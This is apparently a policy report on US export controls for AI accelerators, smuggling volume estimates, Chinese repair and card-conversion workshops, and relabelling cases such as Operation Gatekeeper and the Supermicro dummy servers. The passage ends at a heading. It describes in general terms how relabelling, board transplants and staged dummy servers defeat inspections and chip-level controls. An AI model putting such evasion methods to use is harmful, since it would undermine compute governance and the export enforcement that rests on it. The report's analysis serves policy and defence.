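# Physical modification markets and the limits of hardware controls on AI chips

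## Controls on AI chips and the trade in altered hardware

AI accelerators are processors used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs the ones in greatest demand. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China, but smugglers have still taken large numbers of them there. In response, researchers and legislators have proposed chip-level controls, which are features that report on or restrict a chip's use after sale, such as a location check or a licence that expires.

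A chip-level control has to keep working even though the chip's owner may want to remove it. Workshops and brokers in many countries already repair, relabel and rebuild electronics without the manufacturers' involvement. Their basic skill is rework, which means removing, replacing or resoldering components on a finished circuit board. Much of this work is honest repair, but some of it supplies the grey market, where genuine goods are sold outside the manufacturer's authorised channels, and some of it is fraud. How far this trade could defeat controls on AI chips depends first on where in the hardware a control is located.

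### From die to server

The word "chip" can refer to several different objects. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator that appears in many smuggling cases, the innermost of these is the die, a piece of silicon of about eight square centimetres. It holds 80 billion transistors, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The die contains the arithmetic circuits, the controllers for memory and communication, and any secret key or identity number that the maker has permanently fixed in the silicon.

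The die sits in a package, a sealed unit that also holds several stacks of fast memory. The wiring between die and memory is far too fine for a circuit board, so it runs through a thin layer of silicon beneath them. In consumer graphics cards, by contrast, the memory chips sit outside the package, directly on the board.

The package is soldered to the board, which also carries power-regulating circuits, connectors, and a small memory chip with the firmware, the low-level software that the processor loads as it starts. A typical H100 server holds eight such boards, along with switches that link them, CPUs, network cards, power supplies and cooling. Smugglers often deal in whole servers, so a single order can contain thousands of accelerators.

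Board-level tampering changes components or connections on a board without altering any die, and a well-equipped repair shop has the tools for much of it. Die-level tampering alters or probes the circuits inside a chip and generally requires a laboratory.

### What American export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export accelerators above set performance thresholds. The October 2022 thresholds covered arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they roughly matched the restricted A100 and H100 in arithmetic speed but had lower network bandwidth. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover them. Since November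 2023, BIS has also required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the buyer is located. It restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

US export rules both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences to sell China the H200 (a successor to the H100) and weaker chips. The agency now reviews applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party, and checks on customers and on remote access.

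In November the US government limited sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The new rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences.

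Congress may tighten the controls further. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding several chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class processors, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another, the Chip Security Act, would require a mechanism to detect the diversion of exported chips. None of these bills had become law by early December.

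### Why the proposals moved into the chip

Governments license the export of goods but mostly lose track of them after delivery. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

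BIS has few people to investigate such shipments. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the agency's annual budget for enforcing export controls. The law gives companies little reason to check for smuggling themselves, since exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations.

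*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes three things a regulator might want to know after a sale: where a chip is, who has acquired or can use it, and what they use it for. Export controls depend on someone being able to find these things out, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do so. A mechanism inside the chip would at least stay with the chip wherever it went. Similar mechanisms are common in other products. Apple uses one to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and some video games use one to prevent cheating. But CNAS acknowledges that companies do not typically design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a smuggled chip may well end up with such an attacker.

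Some proposed controls only provide information about chips. A registry of serial numbers records who owns each chip and where it should be, so that an inspector can compare the record with the machines in a data centre. Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its replies to messages from servers at known locations. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. To identify which chip replied, the designs use attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity or state.

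Other controls restrict what the chip can do:

- An expiring licence permits a certain amount of computation, after which the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another.
- An off-switch blocks circuits that the chip needs in order to work unless it has a valid authorisation.
- A sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator and a second processor that supervises it with a casing that resists opening or shows signs of it.
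- A performance limit fixed at manufacture, such as the reduced bandwidth of the H800, holds a chip below a threshold from the start.

Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher James Petrie to scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a die, each of which would check the licence and could shut off essential circuits by itself. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. No single alteration would disable all the blocks, but each one lies exposed on the chip's surface. A single sealed enclosure is easier to harden, but the control then depends entirely on the one processor inside it.

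Many of these controls are still only proposals. Some licensing schemes depend on metering computation on the chip, which Ansari says still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry them. Location checks are much closer to use because they can build on security features that advanced chips already have.

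### How many chips smugglers move

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion of AI chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. The most familiar figure, 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, is the median of an estimate by Grunewald and Fist. They gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand and stressed that they had extrapolated from known cases rather than counted confirmed ones. Sources that repeat the figure often omit the range. For example, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives only 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion.

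Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles in a year. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same inputs for 2024: 38 to 150 sellers, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Seventy-five sellers with 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, would handle 120,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. The number of chips per seller is the largest source of uncertainty. As a rough cross-check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

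Epoch AI extended the estimate through 2025 using two methods. Because smugglers had moved on to newer and faster models, it counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The first method started with allegations of diverted or missing exports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these for error, then scaled them up on the assumption that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the traffic, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method, a seller-by-seller model of the Chinese side like Grunewald and Fist's, gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power.

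Almost nine-tenths of the alleged total behind the export-side figure comes from an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and from chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The true detection rate is also unknown. Epoch AI based its central estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and used a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

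Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the earlier estimate of 140,000. It also compares its total with an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The agreement is limited support because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI reused part of their model. Customs statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons.

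Flows that outsiders can document shipment by shipment are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the traffic. It seems safe to assume that the total is at least tens of thousands of chips a year, and it is probably hundreds of thousands.

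These figures show how much demand there is for restricted chips, but they do not measure altered hardware or show whether workshops could meet that demand once chips carried controls. The smugglers in the reports used shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. They had little reason to modify the circuits, because no widely deployed mechanism stopped an unauthorised owner from using a chip.

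### The argument that altered hardware would defeat the controls

The case for expecting failure has four premises:

1. Workshops can alter AI hardware in volume.
2. The control depends on something they can alter.
3. The alteration goes unnoticed or unpunished.
4. It costs less than it gains.

If all four premises are true of a control, it fails at scale. But a premise may be true of one control and false of another.

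If all 140,000 chips in one smuggling estimate had needed alteration, workshops would have had to process almost 400 a day. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 chips for 2025 would mean about twice that rate. A few examples of skilled work do not show that workshops had that capacity.

The second premise depends on where in the hardware the control sits. People who replace board components for a living can defeat a control that relies on a separate component, but mostly not one that lies wholly inside the die. An important exception is that a design flaw may allow a reusable break, a way past a protection that, once found, works cheaply on every unit of the same design. A laboratory could then do the difficult work once, and workshops would only have to repeat the method. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection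 against physical tampering, by attackers that may include states, among the open challenges.

The gain in the fourth premise is the advantage of an altered chip over whatever else the buyer could get, such as a licensed H200 or a Chinese processor. The cost includes labour, chips ruined in the attempt and the risk of being caught.

That risk falls under the third premise, which matters most for controls that only report. If a workshop removes an off-switch, the buyer has a working accelerator whether or not anyone finds out. A location check doesn't stop a chip from working, so its value depends on what officials do with the answer, or with the lack of one. A chip that stops reporting gives them a lead if someone knows where it should be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats location reports as a way to direct investigators, and notes that locking chips remotely would take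 further mechanisms. CSET wants physical inspections alongside the checks for the same reason. To defeat a reporting control, a workshop therefore has to produce a convincing false answer or have customers beyond the reach of whoever notices that the chip has stopped reporting.

Epoch AI reports that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. Punishment therefore has to fall mainly on the exporters, brokers and data centres outside China that handled a chip before it disappeared. They have reason to worry about a missing chip only if its record leads back to them.

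## Repairing graphics processors and moving them to new boards

The argument that altered hardware would defeat chip-level controls depends on workshops being able to alter AI hardware in volume. Most of the public evidence on this comes from two trades in China. Repair shops in Shenzhen, an electronics hub, fix data-centre accelerators that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. Chinese factories also rebuild gaming graphics cards to fit into AI servers, and some workshops add memory to the cards.

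These jobs change different things:

- A repair makes a faulty board work as it did before. The technician may replace a component or only a fan, and the processor usually stays on its original board.
- A component transplant moves a working processor, often with its memory chips, to another board. Everything else on the old board stays behind.
- A memory upgrade gives a processor more memory than its manufacturer fitted. The processor itself stays the same.

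Transplants and memory upgrades always involve rework, while repairs only sometimes do. None of these jobs alters the circuits inside the die.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Reuters described the repair trade in a July 2025 story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. Two Shenzhen firms told Reuters that they mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and other processors. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a separate company for AI chips, which now repairs up to 500 a month. Its test room can hold 256 servers, so it can test repaired processors under the conditions of a customer's data centre. The other firm switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025, and says it can fix up to 200 a month.

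The larger firm charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault, and the smaller one about a tenth of the GPU's original price. Their services range from software tests and fan repairs to finding faults in the circuit board or memory and replacing broken parts. Some of the "repaired chips" in these figures may therefore be accelerators that were serviced without any soldering.

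Customers in China have few alternatives to unofficial repair shops because Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products there. In other countries, it usually replaces a defective GPU under a three-year warranty. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and some of the H100s and A100s in China have been running around the clock for years. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage unofficial repairs, and if the shops' figures are even roughly right, many customers find them worth paying for.

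Replacing a broken accelerator has also become more expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, the price of an A100 server in China rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026. American investigators had cracked down on smuggling, and Chinese customs were blocking the H200s that Washington had approved for export. Higher prices should make owners more willing to pay for repairs, but the repair counts date from 2025.

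It is easy to extrapolate too far from those figures. Reuters reported that around a dozen firms offer such repairs. TechRadar, in *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*, combined that count with the larger firm's 500 repairs a month to suggest "tens of thousands" of chips a year. Twelve firms repairing 500 chips a month each would handle 72,000 a year, but the two firms that gave figures claim at most 8,400 a year between them. If each of the other ten matched the smaller of the two, the total would be 32,400.

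Even these lower totals are closer to maximums than to averages. "Up to 500" may describe a good month, and the second firm's figure of 200 is its stated capacity rather than its actual output. The count of a dozen firms comes from the same two companies. They had less to gain from exaggerating because they spoke anonymously, but Reuters offers no independent count.

If a GPU needs repair every two to five years, 8,400 repairs a year would maintain 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs, and 72,000 would maintain 144,000 to 360,000. Estimates of smuggling vary so widely that China could have a fleet of either size, so the failure rate does not show which repair figure is right either.

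The two firms together claim about 23 repairs a day, and the ceiling for the whole trade is about 200 a day, roughly half the rate needed to alter 140,000 smuggled chips in a year. Alterations might go faster than repairs, however, because a repairer has to diagnose a different fault each time, whereas an alteration to defeat a control might be the same on every unit. Capacity can also grow quickly. The larger firm reached its 500 repairs a month within a year of starting on AI chips.

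### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

Factories that transplant processors work more like production lines. The first reports appeared in late November 2023, soon after the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* drew on photographs that a visitor to one factory had posted on a Chinese forum. Workers at the factory were moving the processors and memory chips to more compact boards.

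The reason was mostly size. Gaming versions of the 4090 have such large coolers that one card can take up four slots in a computer. The rebuilt cards take up two, so several can sit side by side in a server. The factory sold the empty boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. Its stock included pallets of cards from several brands, which had reportedly arrived before the ban. If so, the factory was adapting goods that had entered China legally, and the ban mainly made the work worthwhile. A 4090 was selling for over $2,700 in China by then.

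By about August 2025, the same business had expanded to the RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, which is also subject to export restrictions. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a factory where machines did much of the work and shelves held large numbers of the cards. TechRadar concluded that the GPUs "function identically" after the move, which is plausible because the processor and memory are the same parts, but it reports no tests of speed or reliability.

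The largest claims come from a video leaked in October 2026. *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (Fox and Lion, 2026) summarises a Tom's Hardware report that estimated from the footage that workshops were converting thousands of cards a day. A day later, *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip* (Nguyễn, 2026) reported hundreds of cards in total. *NVIDIAの最上位グラボ「GeForce RTX 5090」高騰の裏で、“AIサーバー用に大量魔改造”が横行か* (Kaneko, 2026) reported a large factory and asked in its headline where the factory had obtained so many cards.

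A video can show how many cards are in a room, but not how long they have been there or how many leave each day. Prices give a rough check on the higher estimate. Nasir (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* that the cheapest RTX 5090s in the United States passed $5,000 in September, up from $1,999 at launch. At that price, workshops converting even 1,000 cards a day would spend $5 million a day on them, or about $1.8 billion a year. That would be on the scale of the $2.5 billion server-smuggling scheme in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March.

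Such a trade is possible, but it would be hard to sustain. Fox and Lion also notes that Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090, and that in the United States cards from other brands now start at $8,500. The evidence for hundreds of conversions seems good, but the figure of thousands a day is a guess from leaked footage. If the guess is right, the gaming-card factories already work faster than the 400 conversions a day needed to alter every accelerator smuggled in 2024.

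### Cards with more memory

Other workshops sell cards with two or three times their original memory. The extra memory lets a card hold a larger AI model, though it does not make the processor faster. The added capacity matters most for inference, which means running a trained model.

The buyers range from hobbyists to cloud companies. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* describes cloud companies that rent out cards with added memory, including an RTX 4080 Super with 32 gigabytes (GB) for as little as $0.03 an hour. A card rented continuously at that rate would earn about $260 a year. Around April 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* relayed a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that some Chinese data centres were refurbishing idle 48GB cards and selling them as new. The data centres needed to use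 more than 70 per cent of their capacity to make a profit, but were using less than 20 per cent. Recovering the investment by renting out the cards would have taken three to five years.

Smaller buyers can find such cards on second-hand sites. In *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted*, Nasir reported in 2026 that asking prices for RTX 4080s with enlarged memory had passed 10,000 yuan on Goofish, a Chinese marketplace. Nasir thought the cards looked more like an established part of the second-hand market than one-off projects by repair shops. They have no manufacturer's warranty, and nobody knows how well they withstand long AI workloads.

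At least some of the cards have as much memory as their sellers claim. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* cites a Reddit user whose computer recognised all 48GB. Other claims started as rumours. In December 2025, TechSpot reported a Chinese repair technician's claim that RTX 5080s with 32GB, twice the standard amount, already existed. By September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* listed the 32GB RTX 5080 among the products of Chinese factories.

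| Card | Original memory | Enlarged memory | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11GB | 22GB | about $500 | Nasir |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16GB | 32GB | about 9,200 yuan | Nasir |
| RTX 4080 | 16GB | 32GB | over 10,000 yuan (about $1,480) | Nasir |
| RTX 4090D | 24GB | 48GB | about $2,500 | TweakTown |
| RTX 4090D | 24GB | 48GB | 20,000–40,000 yuan ($2,735–5,470) | Tom's Hardware |
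| RTX 4090 | 24GB | 48GB | $3,400 | TweakTown |
| RTX 5090 | 32GB | 96GB | $3,888 | Tom's Hardware |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from a Shenzhen manufacturer's Alibaba listing, at a price 35 per cent below that of an ordinary RTX 5090 in the United States. Unless the manufacturer had a much cheaper source of cards, it would have been selling the finished product for less than the original card cost. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, also questioned the price and specifications. Tom's Hardware considered the card technically plausible because Nvidia already makes a similar product with 96GB, but a listing does not prove that anyone has received a working card.

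### From gaming cards to data-centre accelerators

Most of the accelerators that governments want to control are harder to alter than gaming cards because their memory is sealed in the package with the processor. A workshop cannot add more by changing chips on the board. The trade in gaming cards with enlarged memory is therefore poor evidence that workshops could add memory to data-centre hardware. Reuters lists memory repairs among the Shenzhen firms' services, but doesn't explain what they do about faulty memory inside an H100's package.

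A transplant is a closer comparison, because a workshop could in principle move the whole package. The technology channel Gamers Nexus spent about three weeks visiting traders and workshops in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan for a video in August 2025. The written version, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), describes independent repair shops that salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. One person the channel met considered it routine to remove a GPU and prepare it for another board. But the banned GPUs include gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, so this does not establish that the shops do the same with H100s.

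Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relays a DigiTimes report from about August 2025 that demand was surging for used A100 and H100 data-centre accelerators, which firms were stripping down and rebuilding into cheap inference systems. Beijing had just discouraged purchases of the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. "Stripping down" might mean moving packages to new boards, but it might equally mean moving complete boards from old servers to new ones, which requires no rework. Tom's Hardware gives no volumes and mentions that reliability was declining.

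There is no known production line for moving H100s to new boards, perhaps partly because there is little demand for one. Factories rebuild gaming cards because the originals fit badly into servers, but Nvidia already makes the H100's board for servers. Until now, the main reason to move an H100 has been a broken board. A control that relied on a component on the board would give owners another reason, and the gaming-card factories show that Chinese companies can build a production line when enough customers want one.

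A production line for rebuilding data-centre accelerators would still be harder to set up than one for gaming cards. The new boards would have to preserve the fast connections between the accelerators in a server, which a gaming card doesn't need. Mistakes would also cost more. Traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200s, a newer data-centre processor, sold for more than 3 million yuan in China in 2025. That is over $50,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server, or roughly ten times the price of an RTX 5090 in September 2026. The evidence that workshops can alter hardware in volume is fairly strong for gaming cards. For data-centre accelerators, the evidence shows that shops repair at least hundreds a month, if the two firms' claims are accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone rebuilds them on a similar scale.

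### Restoring a processor and defeating a control

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that none of it involves defeating a security feature. Someone attacking a control has to make the hardware do what its designers tried to prevent, and may first have to find a flaw they missed. A technician can spend 15 years fixing graphics cards without learning how to do that, because a repair only has to make the hardware work as its designers intended.

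The published record supports the objection. Reports by Reuters, Gamers Nexus and the trade press on repaired, rebuilt and enlarged cards describe no case of a workshop defeating a location check, a licence or any other feature designed to resist the hardware's owner. But this is weak evidence that workshops would fail, because the accelerators they handled had few such features.

Memory upgrades come closest to overriding a manufacturer's decision. Nvidia charges far more for cards with more memory. TweakTown compares the enlarged RTX 4090D, at about $2,500, with a $7,000 Nvidia workstation card that also has 48GB. The workshops are getting around a commercial limit that is worth a lot of money to Nvidia, but the reports do not suggest that anyone had to break a cryptographic protection to do it.

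The RTX 4090D is also a partial test of whether workshops can undo a performance limit. Nvidia made this version of the 4090 for China and reduced its performance to comply with the export rules. A workshop that could restore the missing performance could sell the card for more. Sellers have doubled the card's memory, which sits on the board, but they still offer it as a 4090D, and none of the reports mentions one with its full speed restored. We would expect this if workshops can change what is on the board but not what Nvidia has fixed in the processor. The evidence would be stronger if someone had looked systematically for restored cards.

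Moving a processor to a new board would leave behind any control in a separate component on the old one. If the processor could run without that component, the transplant would remove the control. A protection inside the die moves with the processor, and the factories that rebuild gaming cards have not shown that they can remove one.

Some processors are already removed from their boards before they reach China. Gamers Nexus spoke to a Chinese citizen living in the United States who buys graphics cards, removes the GPUs and ships only those to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. Any label or tracking device on the rest of the card stays in the United States.

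## False labels, serial numbers and the identity of a chip

A smuggler can hide a processor's identity by sticking a new label over the old one, which is easier than taking the processor off its card. This is a simple form of remarking, which means changing the markings on a part so that it passes for something else. Smugglers of AI chips use remarking to make very expensive hardware look ordinary, whereas fraudsters who sell remarked parts into military supply chains usually make old or low-grade components look better than they are.

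### Four ways to identify a chip

A printed mark, such as a name, part number or barcode, is the easiest form of identification to check and also the easiest to fake, since anyone with a printer can make a label. An "H200" sticker is some evidence that the part is an H200, but only if the inspector trusts everyone who has handled it.

An inspector can compare the serial number on a piece of hardware with a registry, and may find that the same number has turned up in two places. But if the inspector reads the number off a sticker, a match shows only that the number belongs to a real product, not that the sticker is on that product.

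Hardware can also store an identifying number electronically, where software can read it. Only working hardware can report the number, so an empty case fails this check. In a component transplant, a number stored on the board stays behind, but one fixed in the die moves with the chip. Neither number is secret, so another device could be made to report the same number.

The strongest way to identify a chip is by its response to a challenge. The inspector sends a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the die. A correct signature shows that whatever replied has the key. A recording of an earlier reply is useless because the message is new each time. A physical fingerprint can serve the same purpose without a stored key, since tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond slightly differently. Neither method shows who is using the chip or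 what for.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia processors to China, has produced both guilty pleas and unproven charges. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026.

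The relabelling is part of separate charges against two other people, which were unproven when the department announced them in December 2025. Both sets of charges rest on affidavits by BIS agents. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025) accuses Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of hiring people to cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. In another *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025) accuses Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of organising an inspection of the relabelled goods and helping to prepare a false story for the authorities.

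Prosecutors have given no total for the hardware that received new labels, so it would be wrong to value it at $160 million. The cases do overlap. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that Hsu placed a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for 300 baseboards, the boards that each join eight GPUs in a server. O'Neill traces GPUs bought by a Houston company to the same logistics firm that stored the relabelled goods.

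The work was quick. O'Neill quotes messages from a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Early on 29 April 2025, Gong announced a job of 60 units, which O'Neill takes to be baseboards, and that evening a member reported that all 60 were finished. At eight GPUs per baseboard, that would be 480 GPUs in a day. One worker told agents that another group member had provided training before the first job, and that the labels were always waiting at the warehouse.

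The new labels described the processors as an "adapter module" or "adapter group", and some gave new serial numbers and a false country of origin. A New York shipping company used similar descriptions in its export filings from March to May 2025 and declared that the goods needed no licence. An official who compared the boxes with the paperwork could have found that they matched.

Agents uncovered the relabelling by talking to people. They learned of the pallets in May 2025, interviewed a representative of the logistics firm, and sent an undercover agent to the warehouse while the relabelling was under way. A worker told the agent that the new labels were for "export purposes". BIS eventually detained baseboards, servers and other equipment worth about $30.3 million.

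The agents could not identify all of the hardware even when they had it in their possession. Fox's inventory includes 23 Nvidia baseboards of "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The stickers had not changed anything inside the boards, so the agents could presumably have identified them by reading the processors' electronic identities.

The smugglers had to identify the goods too. According to Fox, one of them thought the undercover agent had stolen the shipment. He offered $1 million for its return, but wanted it checked before paying. Six inspectors came with photographs of Nvidia labels and of boards with SANDKYAN labels, opened the boxes and counted the contents. Fox doesn't mention any electronic test.

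False labels can also attract attention. In a separate shipment of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, a colleague of Yuan's who was cooperating with agents removed the Nvidia labels. The colleague understood that Yuan did not want the fake ones added because they would look suspicious. The pallet later arrived at a New Jersey warehouse with labels for "contactor controllers". Agents found it by following it from Yuan's office, and they opened all 26 boxes to confirm the contents.

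### Dummy servers with serial numbers

In the Supermicro-related case, prosecutors allege that worthless replicas carried the labels of valuable servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. They allegedly arranged for a Southeast Asian company to pose as the final customer for servers that then went to China in unmarked boxes.

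The Southeast Asian company bought a total of about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but it does not say that all the servers went there.

As the purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that Chang responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data-centre space for all the servers. The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas that stood in for machines already in China.

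Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse with dummies in August 2025, and some of those dummies were there when the Commerce Department inspected it that December. Before the December visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. The Justice Department does not explain where the stickers came from. Matching numbers would have been enough to satisfy an inspector who was checking them against a list.

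Sun is the only one of the three defendants to have pleaded guilty. The plea, on 8 October 2026, covered four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The article attributes the details about the dummy servers to the indictment, so it is unclear how much of that account Sun has admitted. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw's trial has moved from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

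If the allegations are true, inspectors who read serial numbers from stickers and checked them against a registry would have wrongly concluded that every server was in its place. The table compares what each kind of check would probably have found in the two cases.

| What the inspector checks | Relabelled processors | Dummy servers |
|---|---|---|
| Printed mark | An "adapter" from an unknown brand | A Supermicro server |
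| Serial number on a sticker, compared with a database | No record of the new number, or no reason to look | A match |
| Number stored electronically | The original Nvidia identity | No reply |
| Secret key or physical fingerprint | The original identity, with proof | No reply |

Inspectors could have exposed the dummies by switching on a few servers, without any cryptography. To have a good chance of passing such a test, smugglers would need to keep many working machines in the warehouse. Even if half the servers were real, ten chosen at random would all work in only about one in a thousand inspections.

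Electronic checks would have helped less at the American border in Operation Gatekeeper, because the processors were in boxes and nobody was going to unpack an adapter and plug it in. A chip that can prove its identity would be more useful in a data centre, where it could answer a location check under its original identity whatever was printed on its label.

### Why the smugglers left the chips alone

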